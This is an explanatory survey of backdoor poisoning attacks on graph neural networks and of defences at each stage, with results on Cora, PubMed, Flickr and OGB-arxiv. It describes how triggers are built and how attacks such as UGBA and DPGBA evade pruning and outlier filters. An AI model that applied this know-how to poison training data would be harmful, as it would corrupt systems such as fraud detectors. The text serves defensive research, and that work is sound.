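# Detecting backdoor triggers in graph data before and during training

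## How a backdoor enters a graph model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers linked by citations, accounts linked by follows, or atoms linked by bonds in a molecule. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in the model through its training data. The attacker attaches a pattern, called the trigger, to a few training examples and makes sure they have a label the attacker has chosen, called the target class. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but returns the target class whenever the trigger is present. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector for a transaction network. An attacker who had poisoned the detector's training data could later use the trigger to disguise illegal transfers.

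### Graphs, labels and message passing

An attributed graph consists of $N$ nodes, the edges between them, and a feature vector $x_i$ for each node $i$. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. In Cora, a small citation network and standard test graph, each node is a document, its features record the words it contains, and each edge is a citation.

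Node classification predicts the label of every node in a graph when only some nodes are labeled. Graph classification predicts a single label for a whole graph. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on graph classification, such as detecting whether a Twitter account is fake from the network around it. Most later attacks target node classification.

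GNNs make these predictions by message passing: each layer of the network recomputes a node's representation from its own previous representation and those of its neighbours. The commonest version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined by the layer rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

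$H^{(l)}$ is the matrix of node representations at layer $l$, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the matrix of raw features. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix $I$, which links every node to itself so that its own features count too. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. For a single node the rule becomes

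$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in \mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours. The new representation is a weighted sum over the neighbourhood. With two layers, the usual number, information travels two steps along the edges.

The weights in that sum explain why a small addition to a graph can have a considerable effect. Suppose a node has three neighbours and someone attaches a fourth that has no other edges. Then $\tilde d_i = 5$ and the new node has $\tilde d_j = 2$, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$. This is more than the weight of 0.2 given to the original node's own features and to any neighbour that has four neighbours itself. The new node's contribution also grows in proportion to its feature values, so large values increase its effect further.

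Summing over neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or the same label. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its class. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 80% for a two-layer GCN, against 56% for an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the edges. A backdoor exploits the model's reliance on neighbours by adding a neighbour that the attacker controls.

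### One poisoning from start to finish

Zhang and Dai run experiments on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 documents in three classes. The attacker chooses 40 nodes in the training graph, attaches a trigger of at most three new nodes to each, and labels the 40 with the target class. These 40 are the poisoned nodes, which papers also call target nodes or victim nodes. The triggers add at most 120 nodes to the graph.

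The attacker's part in training ends there. Whoever trains the model minimises the usual loss over all labelled nodes, which now splits into two sums:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{v_i\in \mathcal V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(v_i),y_i\big)\;+\sum_{v_i\in \mathcal V_P}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde v_i),y_t\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal V_L$ the clean labelled nodes with labels $y_i$, $\mathcal V_P$ the poisoned nodes, $\tilde v_i$ a node with its trigger attached, and $y_t$ the target class. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the listed label less probability. The person training the model sees a single list of labelled nodes rather than two separate sums. The poisoned nodes come from different parts of the graph and may have little in common except their triggers, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to associate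 the trigger with the target class.

After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to a new node, and the model assigns that node to the target class. With UGBA, one of the four standard attacks described below, this worked on 92.3% of the triggered PubMed nodes. The poisoned model classified 84.9% of nodes without a trigger correctly, the same as a model trained on the clean graph, so checking only its ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

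How many nodes the attacker must poison depends on the attack and on the graph. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, varied this number on OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. An older attack, GTA, succeeded on 37% of test nodes with 80 poisoned nodes and on 95% with 2,400. Even 2,400 nodes are only 1.4% of the graph, so a defender has few poisoned nodes to find.

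### How experiments score an attack

All this work uses two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes or graphs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test data without triggers. For example, if a tester attaches triggers to 100 of 200 test nodes and the model assigns 92 of those 100 to the target class, the ASR is 92%. If the model labels 85 of the other 100 correctly, the clean accuracy is 85%. A good defence lowers the ASR without changing the clean accuracy.

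An attack success rate (ASR) well above zero does not by itself prove a backdoor. Some test nodes may already belong to the target class, and a model may predict that class by chance. Zhang, Jia and colleagues therefore reported success on graphs whose true label was not the target. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, instead compare the ASR with $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. PubMed has three classes, so the reference is 33%, and an attack that scores 30% there has had almost no effect.

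Most tests for node classification use an inductive split, in which the test nodes are absent from the training graph, rather than a transductive one, in which they are present but unlabelled. Dai and colleagues remove a random 20% of the nodes before the attack. They later add triggers to half of these to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and leave the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. This setup imitates a social network that keeps gaining users. The attacker must produce triggers that work on unseen nodes, and a defender who inspects the training graph sees none of the nodes that will be attacked at test time.

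Four graphs carry most of the evidence. The last two columns come from the experiments of Zhang and Dai:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Poisoned nodes | Clean accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 10 | 83.9% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 85.1% |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 160 | 46.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 565 | 65.9% |

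Flickr links image captions that share properties, and the other three graphs are citation networks. GNNs do worst on Flickr, where they classify fewer than half the nodes correctly even without an attack. Published sizes differ slightly. The attack papers list 1,443 features for Cora, while Kipf and Welling list 1,433, and some tables list about twice as many edges as others, presumably because they count each link in both directions. The number of poisoned nodes varies more and matters more. Some papers poison 10 nodes in Cora, and others poison 40.

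### Labels, attackers and defenders

In the PubMed example, the attacker assigned the target class to nodes regardless of their true class. This is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned nodes have the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. *DShield*, a defence that Yu, Ma and colleagues presented in 2025, follows earlier studies in dividing attacks this way. The two clean-label attacks it describes change the poisoned nodes' features but not their edges, so a search for wrong labels or odd connections finds nothing.

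Clean labels make a model less likely to learn the trigger, because a poisoned node's own features already point to the target class, but the attack can still succeed. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built clean-label versions of two standard attacks, UGBA and DPGBA, each using a one-node trigger and ten poisoned nodes. Without any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92% for the UGBA version and 54% for the DPGBA version.

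Most papers assume an attacker who can read the training data, attach triggers and labels to a limited number of nodes before training, and attach triggers again at test time. This attacker does not know which GNN the defender will train, and tests triggers on a substitute model instead.

The defender usually has the whole poisoned graph, including its features, edges and labels, and controls the training, but does not know which nodes carry a trigger or which class is the target. Yu and colleagues also assume that the defender does not know the kind of attack, the size of the trigger or the contamination rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Their defender has no set of nodes known to be clean, because checking nodes by hand costs too much. Other defences work on a finished model or at test time, but this defender starts with the graph and must find a property that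 triggers have and ordinary nodes lack.

### Why graphs are harder than images

Research on backdoors began with images, where a trigger might be a small patch in one corner. Several habits from that work carry over badly to graphs, because nodes are connected by edges while the images in a dataset are separate. A defender can delete an image without affecting the rest, but deleting a suspicious node changes the input of its neighbours. In a two-layer GCN, a trigger node's features reach the poisoned node in the first layer and that node's clean neighbours in the second, so the trigger changes the representations of nodes the attacker never touched. Yu and colleagues consider node classification the harder case for this reason. In graph classification each sample is a separate graph, much as in image classification, and they regard image defences as usable there.

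A trigger in a graph can be a structure, a set of features, or both. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a purely structural trigger. Their attack picked existing nodes of a graph at random and replaced the connections among them with a fixed pattern. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that changing features alone was enough on some graph data. A trigger has no fixed place or size to search for, because graphs have no coordinates and differ in their number of nodes. The same attack may also attach its trigger differently on different datasets. Yang and colleagues observed DPGBA joining its trigger to the poisoned node by one edge on Cora and by three on OGB-arxiv.

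Wrong labels are also hard to spot by eye in graph data. A person can easily see that a picture of a stop sign shouldn't be labelled "speed limit", but has almost no way to judge the label of a node described by a vector of 500 numbers and a list of neighbours.

A graph attacker usually creates new nodes, with no built-in limit on their features, whereas an image trigger has to fit into an existing picture, which keeps it small. Zhang and Dai argue that models memorise extreme features more easily than ordinary ones, so an attack that optimises only for success tends to produce triggers that look like nothing else in the data. Several defences depend on triggers being this unusual.

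### The four standard attacks and their traces

Nearly every paper on defences for node classification reports results against some or all of the same four attacks. The later attacks remove traces that made the earlier ones detectable.

SBA, Zhang, Jia and colleagues' attack, uses randomly generated subgraphs as triggers. When used on whole graphs, it had a 90% success rate on the Twitter data with a trigger about 30% as large as the average graph. The versions for node classification, which attach the random subgraph as new nodes, are mostly weak. How visible they are depends on the test. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes SBA as easy to notice, but Zhang and Dai, who generated the trigger features from the mean and spread of the clean data, found that an outlier detector did not remove the triggers.

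GTA uses a small network, trained only to make the attack succeed, to generate a separate trigger for each node. The triggers differ from the nodes they attach to. When Dai and colleagues measured the similarity of connected nodes on OGB-arxiv, the edges GTA added had low scores. These edges break homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be similar, so pruning targets them by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes.

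UGBA, from the same paper, removes this trace by making each trigger node similar to its neighbours. The measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length: multiply every value of $x$ by ten and the result is the same. UGBA's triggers point the right way but have unusually large values. In a two-dimensional plot of PubMed's features, Zhang and Dai found the triggers of both GTA and UGBA far away from the clean nodes. Both are therefore outliers, open to methods that look for atypical nodes.

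Zhang and Dai then proposed DPGBA, an attack with in-distribution triggers, whose features resemble those of ordinary nodes. Since the features can no longer be extreme, the attack relies on triggers that give different poisoned nodes similar representations inside the model, close to those of the target class. A defender will probably miss this similarity by examining the raw features, but may detect it by training a model on the poisoned graph and studying the model's behaviour.

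The table gives the range of ASR over the four benchmark graphs with no defence, first in the experiments of Zhang and Dai and then in those of Yang and colleagues:

| Attack | Main trace | ASR, 2024 experiments | ASR, 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | random structure | 0–45.3% | 28.6–90.0% |
| GTA | unlike its neighbours, extreme features | 88.1–92.5% | 93.7–100% |
| UGBA | like its neighbours, extreme features | 92.5–98.2% | 91.8–100% |
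| DPGBA | ordinary features, similar representations | 92.6–96.7% | 91.7–95.2% |

The figures for the three later attacks agree fairly well, but those for SBA do not. Most of the gap comes from Flickr, where SBA never succeeded in the 2024 results but succeeded on 90% of nodes in the 2026 results. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks for strength, as earlier researchers had, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Their stronger attacks were also easier to detect. On Cora, GTA lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 75.9%, a loss that a defender with some trustworthy test data could have noticed without looking for a trigger.

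## Why most defences act before or during training

The traces described so far lie in the training graph or appear in a model trained on it. A defender could instead examine the finished model, or the inputs it receives in use. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, sorts defences into four stages by when they act. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defences from all fields of machine learning, describes what the defender can use at each stage.

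| Stage | What the defender has | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | the training data | remove the triggers, so that the model never learns them |
| During training | the data, the model and control of the training run | train a clean model on data that may contain triggers |
| After training | a finished model, usually without its training data | find out whether the model has a backdoor, and remove it |
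| At test time | each new input and the model's prediction for it | stop a trigger from working, even if the model has a backdoor |

The line between defences before training and defences during training is blurred. *MM-BD* (2022), which proposes a test for finished models, classifies deleting suspicious samples as a defence during training, and many data filters train their own model to decide what to delete. A useful rule is to count a method as acting before training if it produces a cleaned graph ready for ordinary training, and as acting during training if it changes how the final model learns.

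### Where the graph defences fall

Three defences for node classification clean the graph before training. Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, OD deletes outliers, and SimGuard, from *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, looks for clusters of similar trigger nodes. For graph classification, *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) searches the training set for poisoned graphs. RIGBD, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, acts during training. It deletes edges at random to find some of the poisoned nodes, then trains the model to resist their triggers. DShield also requires control of the training run.

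GCleaner and GraphNAD repair a model after training. Three other methods, described below, work at test time: GraphProt and two forms of certified voting.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022), E-SAGE and *DMGNN* (2024) use a trained model to find the parts of a graph that drive a prediction, so that the defender can remove a suspected trigger. These defences are hard to classify by when they act, because in principle they could examine either the training data or new inputs. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) classed E-SAGE as a way to clean data before training. But in *Defense-as-a-Service*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote that research on graph defences centres on triggers in test graphs, and gave explanation methods as an example.

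Six of these fourteen defences clearly act before or during training. Only if the three explanation methods also count, making nine, do most of the defences act that early. The claim is much stronger for node classification alone, because GCleaner, GraphNAD, GraphProt and the older form of certified voting all target graph classification. This probably explains why Yang, Tang and colleagues, who study node classification, describe existing defences as mainly robust training or the detection of poisoned nodes.

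In machine learning as a whole, by contrast, Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the 183 defences act after training and 33% during it, while few act before it. They consider this a weakness of the field, since a defence applied to a finished model begins after the attack has succeeded.

A defender can also use Prune and OD on both the training graph and nodes that arrive later, without changing the threshold. Neither method needs labels. Prune compares the features of connected nodes, and OD checks how well an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, can reproduce a node's features.

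### The case for the training stage

A model learns to associate a trigger with the target class during training, so it cannot learn this association if the triggers have already been removed. Even partial removal may help, since GTA succeeded far less often on OGB-arxiv when the attacker poisoned fewer nodes. Clean training data do not guarantee safety, because some triggers can fool a model that never saw them. Clean data also cannot protect against an attacker who edits the model's weights directly, which the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) lists as a possible future attack.

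A defender who has the training graph also sees many triggers, attached to nodes that share a label. *Boosting Graph Robustness* found that on Cora, almost all of GTA's trigger nodes had nearly the same features, as did almost all of DPGBA's. A defender can see this repetition only when several triggers are present, but an attacker needs only one trigger to change a prediction at test time.

Experiments rarely reproduce that situation. Testers usually attach triggers to many test nodes at once, and Chen and colleagues object that the triggers then affect each other's nodes and distort the measured ASR. A screening method that looks for repetition would also detect many triggers more easily than a single one. However, a defender can reuse information from the training graph. SimGuard trains a detector on the triggers it finds there and applies it to new nodes.

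Training data also includes labels, which can help the defender find poisoned nodes. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned node's features may suggest one class while its label gives another. A new node arrives without a label, so the defender can compare its features only with the model's own prediction. Even in training data, a mismatch points to the node that carries the trigger rather than to the trigger itself, and a clean-label attack produces no such mismatch. Abad and colleagues report that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against dirty-label attacks, so published results may overstate the effectiveness of methods that rely on wrong labels.

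Before deployment, the defender can also delete data that looks suspicious and train again. This advantage depends more on access to the data than on timing, since anyone who keeps the data can return to it months later. The advantage is greatest for small models. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, argue that as models grow, the cost of training from scratch pushes users towards models that someone else has trained.

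A final advantage of these defences is that many need no data known to be clean. Prune and OD need none, but *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* needs a small validation set to determine the boundary between clean and poisoned samples. The advantage is greater over repairing a trained model than over screening test graphs, because GraphProt, a screening method, needs only the test graph and several predictions from the model.

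A defence that controls training can still fail if it looks for the wrong trace of a trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that most graph defences assume triggers disturb the graph's structure, and that RIGBD becomes less reliable against feature triggers, which do not change the edges. According to Yang, Tang and colleagues, robust training also often requires many altered versions of the graph and can lower clean accuracy.

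Chen and colleagues tested their own attack against three robust GNNs on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or edge. The attack, whose trigger is a link to one chosen node, had an ASR of 91–100% on the ordinary models and 89.3–100% on the robust ones. This shows that general robustness is a poor substitute for finding the trigger, but the result is little evidence about RIGBD or DShield, because the three robust models were designed to resist altered graphs in general rather than backdoors.

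### The cost of screening at test time

*Boosting Graph Robustness* gives another reason to search for triggers during training: processing the whole graph at inference takes too much computation. How true this is depends on the method. Checking every pair of nodes in OGB-arxiv takes about 14 billion comparisons, and repeating that whenever a node arrives would be impractical. Clustering can take nearly as much computation without an efficient way to find nearby nodes.

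Pruning takes far less computation. A new node with four neighbours needs four comparisons, plus a few more if the defender also checks the edges one step further out. Outlier detection needs one pass through an already trained autoencoder. Neither method reprocesses the rest of the graph. Graph classification takes even less work because the graphs are often small. Graphs in PROTEINS, a standard set of protein structures, average 39 nodes, and a graph of that size has only 741 pairs of nodes.

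Some test-time methods are slow because they call the model many times for each input. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed three of them in *TIMEGUARD*, using models that forecast time series. On traffic data, 200 samples took 2.5 seconds without a defence and 9.9, 38 and 278 seconds with the three defences. The slowest, STRIP, was also little better than guessing at telling triggered samples from clean ones. These figures come from forecasting rather than graphs, but they show that running time can vary almost thirtyfold between methods, so it is an overstatement to say that test-time screening in general is too slow.

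Unlike defences at earlier stages, screening at test time may also identify who is trying to use the backdoor, as *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out. The same paper notes that defenders can combine defences from different stages.

### Models obtained ready-trained

The argument for defending before or during training fails when a defender downloads a model or pays another company to train one, because there may be no training graph to inspect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *No Matter What You Do* that a defender who detects a backdoor may not want to discard the model, which can be expensive to replace. They designed GCleaner to remove the model's learned response to the trigger.

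GCleaner first reconstructs a trigger from the model's behaviour. It uses an explanation method to find nodes in clean graphs that matter little to the prediction, and replaces them with a candidate trigger. It then adjusts the candidate until different graphs containing it have very similar representations inside the model, as they would if they contained the real trigger. In the next step, backdoor unlearning, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data (that is, trains it a little further). The defender then trains the original model to match this copy, called the teacher, on clean graphs and on graphs with the reconstructed trigger.

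In tests on four graph datasets, GCleaner reduced the attack success rate to 10% with almost no loss of accuracy, using clean data equal to 1% of the dataset. It assumes that it can find one trigger that works on any graph. This seems less likely to hold for attacks that generate a different trigger for each input, such as GTA, unless those triggers are as similar as *Boosting Graph Robustness* found on Cora.

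Fine-tuning the poisoned model directly is simpler but often inadequate. Zhang, Rao and colleagues tried it on PROTEINS after a GTA attack, where the ASR averaged 93.9% before repair. With 20% of the data available as clean examples, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 22.9% for one type of GNN but only to 63.4% for a GCN. Distillation, in which the model learns from a fine-tuned teacher, reduced the GCN's ASR to only 59.2%. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, but that amount was not enough for the GCN. PROTEINS also has only two classes, and the models misclassify about a quarter of the graphs, so an ASR near 25% may partly reflect ordinary errors.

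GraphNAD, a method from the same researchers, trains the model to match its teacher's intermediate layers and the relations between them, as well as its final output. They report an ASR below 5% with 3% clean data and an accuracy loss within 5%. When the clean data came from a public dataset with a different distribution, the ASR could fall below 10%. This matters because a defender without the training set may also have no clean sample from the same source.

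### Voting at test time

Some defenders can only send the model inputs and read its predictions. GraphProt, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, is designed for them. It clusters the nodes of each test graph into two groups by their connections, and separately into two by their features. It removes the nodes that are in the smaller group both times, samples many subgraphs from the rest, and takes the model's most common prediction for them. Most subgraphs should contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor. Across three attacks and six datasets, GraphProt reduced the attack success rate by 86% on average and clean accuracy by 3.5%.

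GraphProt comes with no proof, whereas certified voting guarantees that a sufficiently small trigger cannot change the result. Suppose the defender splits a graph into parts, the model votes on each part, and a trigger can reach at most $k$ parts. Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning class before the trigger is present, and $n_b$ the number for the runner-up. Each vote that changes can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the winner stays the same whenever

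$$n_a-n_b>2k.$$

If the vote is 70 to 30, a trigger that reaches 19 parts cannot change the outcome, even if the model has a backdoor. This guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so if the model misclassifies the clean graph, it will misclassify the triggered one too.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues had already tried a related method, randomised smoothing, when they introduced graph backdoors in 2020. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, takes a vote, and calculates a statistical limit on the trigger's effect. They found that it worked in some cases but not in others. For images, *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* cites a test in which the method could not guarantee any correct predictions once triggers reached moderate size. Certified voting needs no clean data, but it requires small triggers, many predictions per input, and parts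 of the input that contain enough information for a reliable vote.

### Federated training

In federated training, several participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange model updates instead of the data. An attacker can poison one participant's graphs, which nobody else can inspect. *Graph Neural Backdoor* notes that participants' data often differ in distribution. A central search for outliers would therefore have trouble telling a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data, even with access to everyone's graphs.

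Each honest participant can still clean its own graph, but this doesn't remove triggers from the others' graphs. The organiser can repair the shared model if it has some clean data, or use voting at test time. GCleaner assumes an attacker who controls all the training, which is a stronger attacker than one malicious participant, so it should in principle work in federated training too, although this is inferred rather than measured.

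### Continual learning

A model may also learn tasks one after another. If the poison was in the first task's data, a defender who examines only the current data will not find the trigger.

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training erases a backdoor, using CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, split into 35 tasks of two classes each. At the end, the ASR of eight ordinary graph attacks had fallen to about 3% when the model had to choose among all 70 classes. But clean accuracy in those runs was only 14–19%, against 78% without an attack. The models had forgotten most of what they had learned, so the result is weak evidence that a well-functioning model would forget a backdoor. When the tester told the model which task each node belonged to, leaving two possible classes, the ASR was 50–55%, close to chance.

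The attack that Li and colleagues designed to persist had an ASR of 98.7% after all 35 tasks, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Methods that stop a model forgetting old tasks also helped preserve the backdoor. With OD the ASR was 95.6%, and with RIGBD it was 94.2%. AGNNCert, a recent form of certified voting, left it at 98.5%, presumably because the triggers affected too many votes for its guarantee to apply. A²GBD, the strongest of the five defences tested, reduced the ASR only to 89.4% and lowered accuracy by nine points.

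This comparison favours the attacker, who could also manipulate training during the first task. OD and RIGBD normally assume the defender controls training from the start. In continual learning, that means checking each task's data before the model learns from it, and keeping the data in case a later method finds something the first check missed.

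## Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

The simplest way to search a training graph for triggers is to compare the two nodes at the ends of each edge. Under homophily, connected nodes tend to be similar, so an edge between two very different nodes, such as one of GTA's trigger edges, is suspect. This rule assumes that trigger edges connect less similar nodes than nearly all ordinary edges do.

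### Prune and Prune+LD

Dai and colleagues proposed a defence called Prune in the paper that introduced UGBA, to show how easily a defender could remove the triggers of earlier attacks. It has four steps:

1. For every edge, compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}=\cos(x_i,x_j)$ of the raw features of its two nodes.
2. Choose a cutoff $\tau$ so that about 10% of the edges score below it.
3. Delete every edge with $s_{ij}<\tau$.
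4. Train an ordinary GNN on the graph that remains.

The cutoff is about 0.1 for Cora, 0.2 for PubMed, 0.4 for Flickr and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv. Suppose two papers in Cora each contain 20 of the listed words. If they share four of these words, their similarity is 4/20 = 0.2 and the edge stays. If they share only one, their similarity is 0.05 and Prune deletes the edge.

The most important edge to prune is the one joining the trigger to the poisoned node, because deleting it disconnects the trigger completely. Deleting only the edges inside the trigger is less effective. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on 83% of nodes even with a single-node trigger, which has no inner edges to delete.

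In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned node that loses its trigger to pruning still has the target class as its label, so the model learns that an ordinary-looking node belongs to the wrong class. Prune+LD (label discarding) therefore also ignores the labels of both nodes at every deleted edge. These nodes stay in the graph and still pass messages, but they no longer count in the training loss.

Mistakes that remove labels do more harm than those that remove edges, because a clean node that loses one edge still has its others, while one that loses its label no longer contributes directly to training. These mistakes are common. On Cora, *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* found that Prune flagged every GTA trigger node joined to a poisoned node, but only 0.86% of the nodes it flagged were triggers, or about 115 clean nodes for each trigger. Low precision is almost unavoidable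 when a defender deletes a tenth of all edges to find a few dozen trigger edges.

### Earlier similarity filters

Researchers filtered edges by similarity before applying the idea to graph backdoors. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik published in 2020, was a defence against attackers who add or change edges to cause errors. During training, it adjusts the weight of each edge by how similar its nodes are, so that dissimilar neighbours contribute less. Prune instead decides once, before training, whether to keep each edge.

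*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) calls such methods "homophily defenders" because they are meant to restore the homophily that an attack has disturbed. The original GNNGuard code compared every pair of nodes. The 2022 paper's version compares only connected nodes and prunes edges whose similarity is below a threshold. On OGB-arxiv, this reduces the number of comparisons from 14 billion to about 1.2 million.

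GNNGuard has had mixed results against backdoors. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, it reduced GTA's attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv but only to 40% on Cora. UGBA's ASR stayed above 94% on five of six graphs and was 43% on the sixth, Cora. *Boosting Graph Robustness* reports nearly the reverse for UGBA, with an ASR of 100% on Cora and 5% on PubMed. Differences in how the two groups set up the attack may explain this, but the disagreement makes any single figure for GNNGuard unreliable.

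### How well pruning worked

Dai and colleagues tested both versions of pruning on three types of GNN, with 10 to 160 poisoned nodes depending on the graph. The table gives the average ASR in per cent, first with no defence, then with Prune, then with Prune+LD. The SBA figures are for the variant that generates trigger features from the mean and spread of the clean data.

| Graph | SBA | GTA | UGBA |
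|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 42.5 → 19.6 → 17.5 | 90.3 → 17.6 → 18.4 | 97.0 → 98.9 → 95.3 |
| PubMed | 32.0 → 22.1 → 22.1 | 86.6 → 28.1 → 22.0 | 92.3 → 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Flickr | 0 → 0 → 0 | 88.6 → 0 → 0 | 97.4 → 90.3 → 96.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 11.3 → 0.01 → 0.02 | 75.0 → 0.01 → 0.03 | 96.6 → 93.1 → 91.0 |

Pruning almost completely defeats GTA. The attack's remaining success rate is 28% on PubMed, below the 33% expected by chance with three classes, and 18% on Cora, slightly above the 14% expected by chance there. Discarding labels adds little here because so few labels were wrong.

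Label discarding (LD) helped more in a separate test with 2,400 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Prune reduced the success rate of the same SBA variant from 70.8% to 31.2%, and Prune+LD reduced it to 15.3%. For GTA, Prune reduced the success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, and Prune+LD reduced it to 0.04%. Label discarding therefore seems most useful when the attacker has altered many labels and pruning misses some of the triggers.

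On graphs under GTA attack, Prune lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points on Flickr and 1.6 on OGB-arxiv, and left it almost unchanged on Cora and PubMed. Prune+LD lowered it by a further 2.9 points on Cora, where only about 270 nodes had labels to begin with. On graphs with no attack, Prune lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 3.4 points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv but did not lower it on PubMed. It is unclear why Prune lowered accuracy on Cora when the graph was clean but not when it was poisoned.

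The loss of accuracy on clean graphs matters because a defender doesn't know in advance whether a graph contains a trigger, and a cutoff set at the lowest 10% deletes that many edges even if it doesn't. A method that gradually reduces the influence of suspicious nodes can avoid this loss. CoGBD, the defence in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, weights nodes by reconstruction error. On clean graphs, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was about the same as an ordinary GCN's.

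*E-SAGE* (2024) supports the main result. It reports that Prune cut GTA's ASR from 95.0% to 6.7% on Cora and from 90.0% to 4.3% on PubMed, while UGBA's fell only from 80.1% to 75.8% on Cora and from 93.2% to 92.9% on PubMed. The Prune figures from Zhang, Lin and colleagues are weaker support because they probably come from the earlier paper by Dai and colleagues rather than a new test. The two papers' figures for GTA and UGBA on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv match to the second decimal place, even though the later paper describes attacks with more poisoned nodes.

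### Graphs where unlike nodes connect

In some networks, ordinary edges join different kinds of nodes. A payment, for example, may link a shopper to a wholesaler whose account has little in common with the shopper's. Many legitimate edges then have low similarity, so a similarity score can't distinguish them from a trigger edge with the same score. Raising the cutoff enough to remove the trigger edge would also delete much of the real network, including edges that a GNN designed for such graphs uses to make its predictions.

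Ordinary similarity between connected nodes can vary widely from graph to graph. About 90% of Cora's edges score above its cutoff of 0.1, a score that would be extremely low on OGB-arxiv, where the cutoff is 0.8. Choosing the cutoff by the percentage of edges to prune adjusts for a graph's average similarity, but it cannot separate trigger edges from clean ones if their scores overlap.

The published tests of Prune provide little evidence about this case, since most use citation and collaboration networks, where homophily is strong. On heterogeneous graphs, Chen and colleagues had to extract subgraphs along fixed sequences of node types before they could apply Prune.

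### Triggers that resemble their neighbours

UGBA is designed to evade this rule by constraining its edges to connect similar nodes. Dai and colleagues plotted edge similarities on OGB-arxiv and found that the scores of UGBA's edges fell among those of clean edges. *Boosting Graph Robustness* reports that Prune found none of UGBA's trigger nodes on Cora or PubMed and 20% on CiteSeer, another small citation network. A version of UGBA without the similarity constraint did much worse against Prune+LD, which is good evidence that similarity protects the triggers.

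Pruning can even strengthen a trigger it misses. In the earlier example, a node has three clean neighbours and one trigger node, and the trigger node has a weight of 0.32 in a GCN. If Prune deletes one of the clean edges, that weight rises to $1/\sqrt{4\times 2}\approx 0.35$. This may be why UGBA's success rate on Cora rose slightly after pruning, although a difference of two points could also be chance. The apparent drop on Flickr, from 97.4% to 90.3%, came entirely from one of the three GNN types, whose results varied widely between runs.

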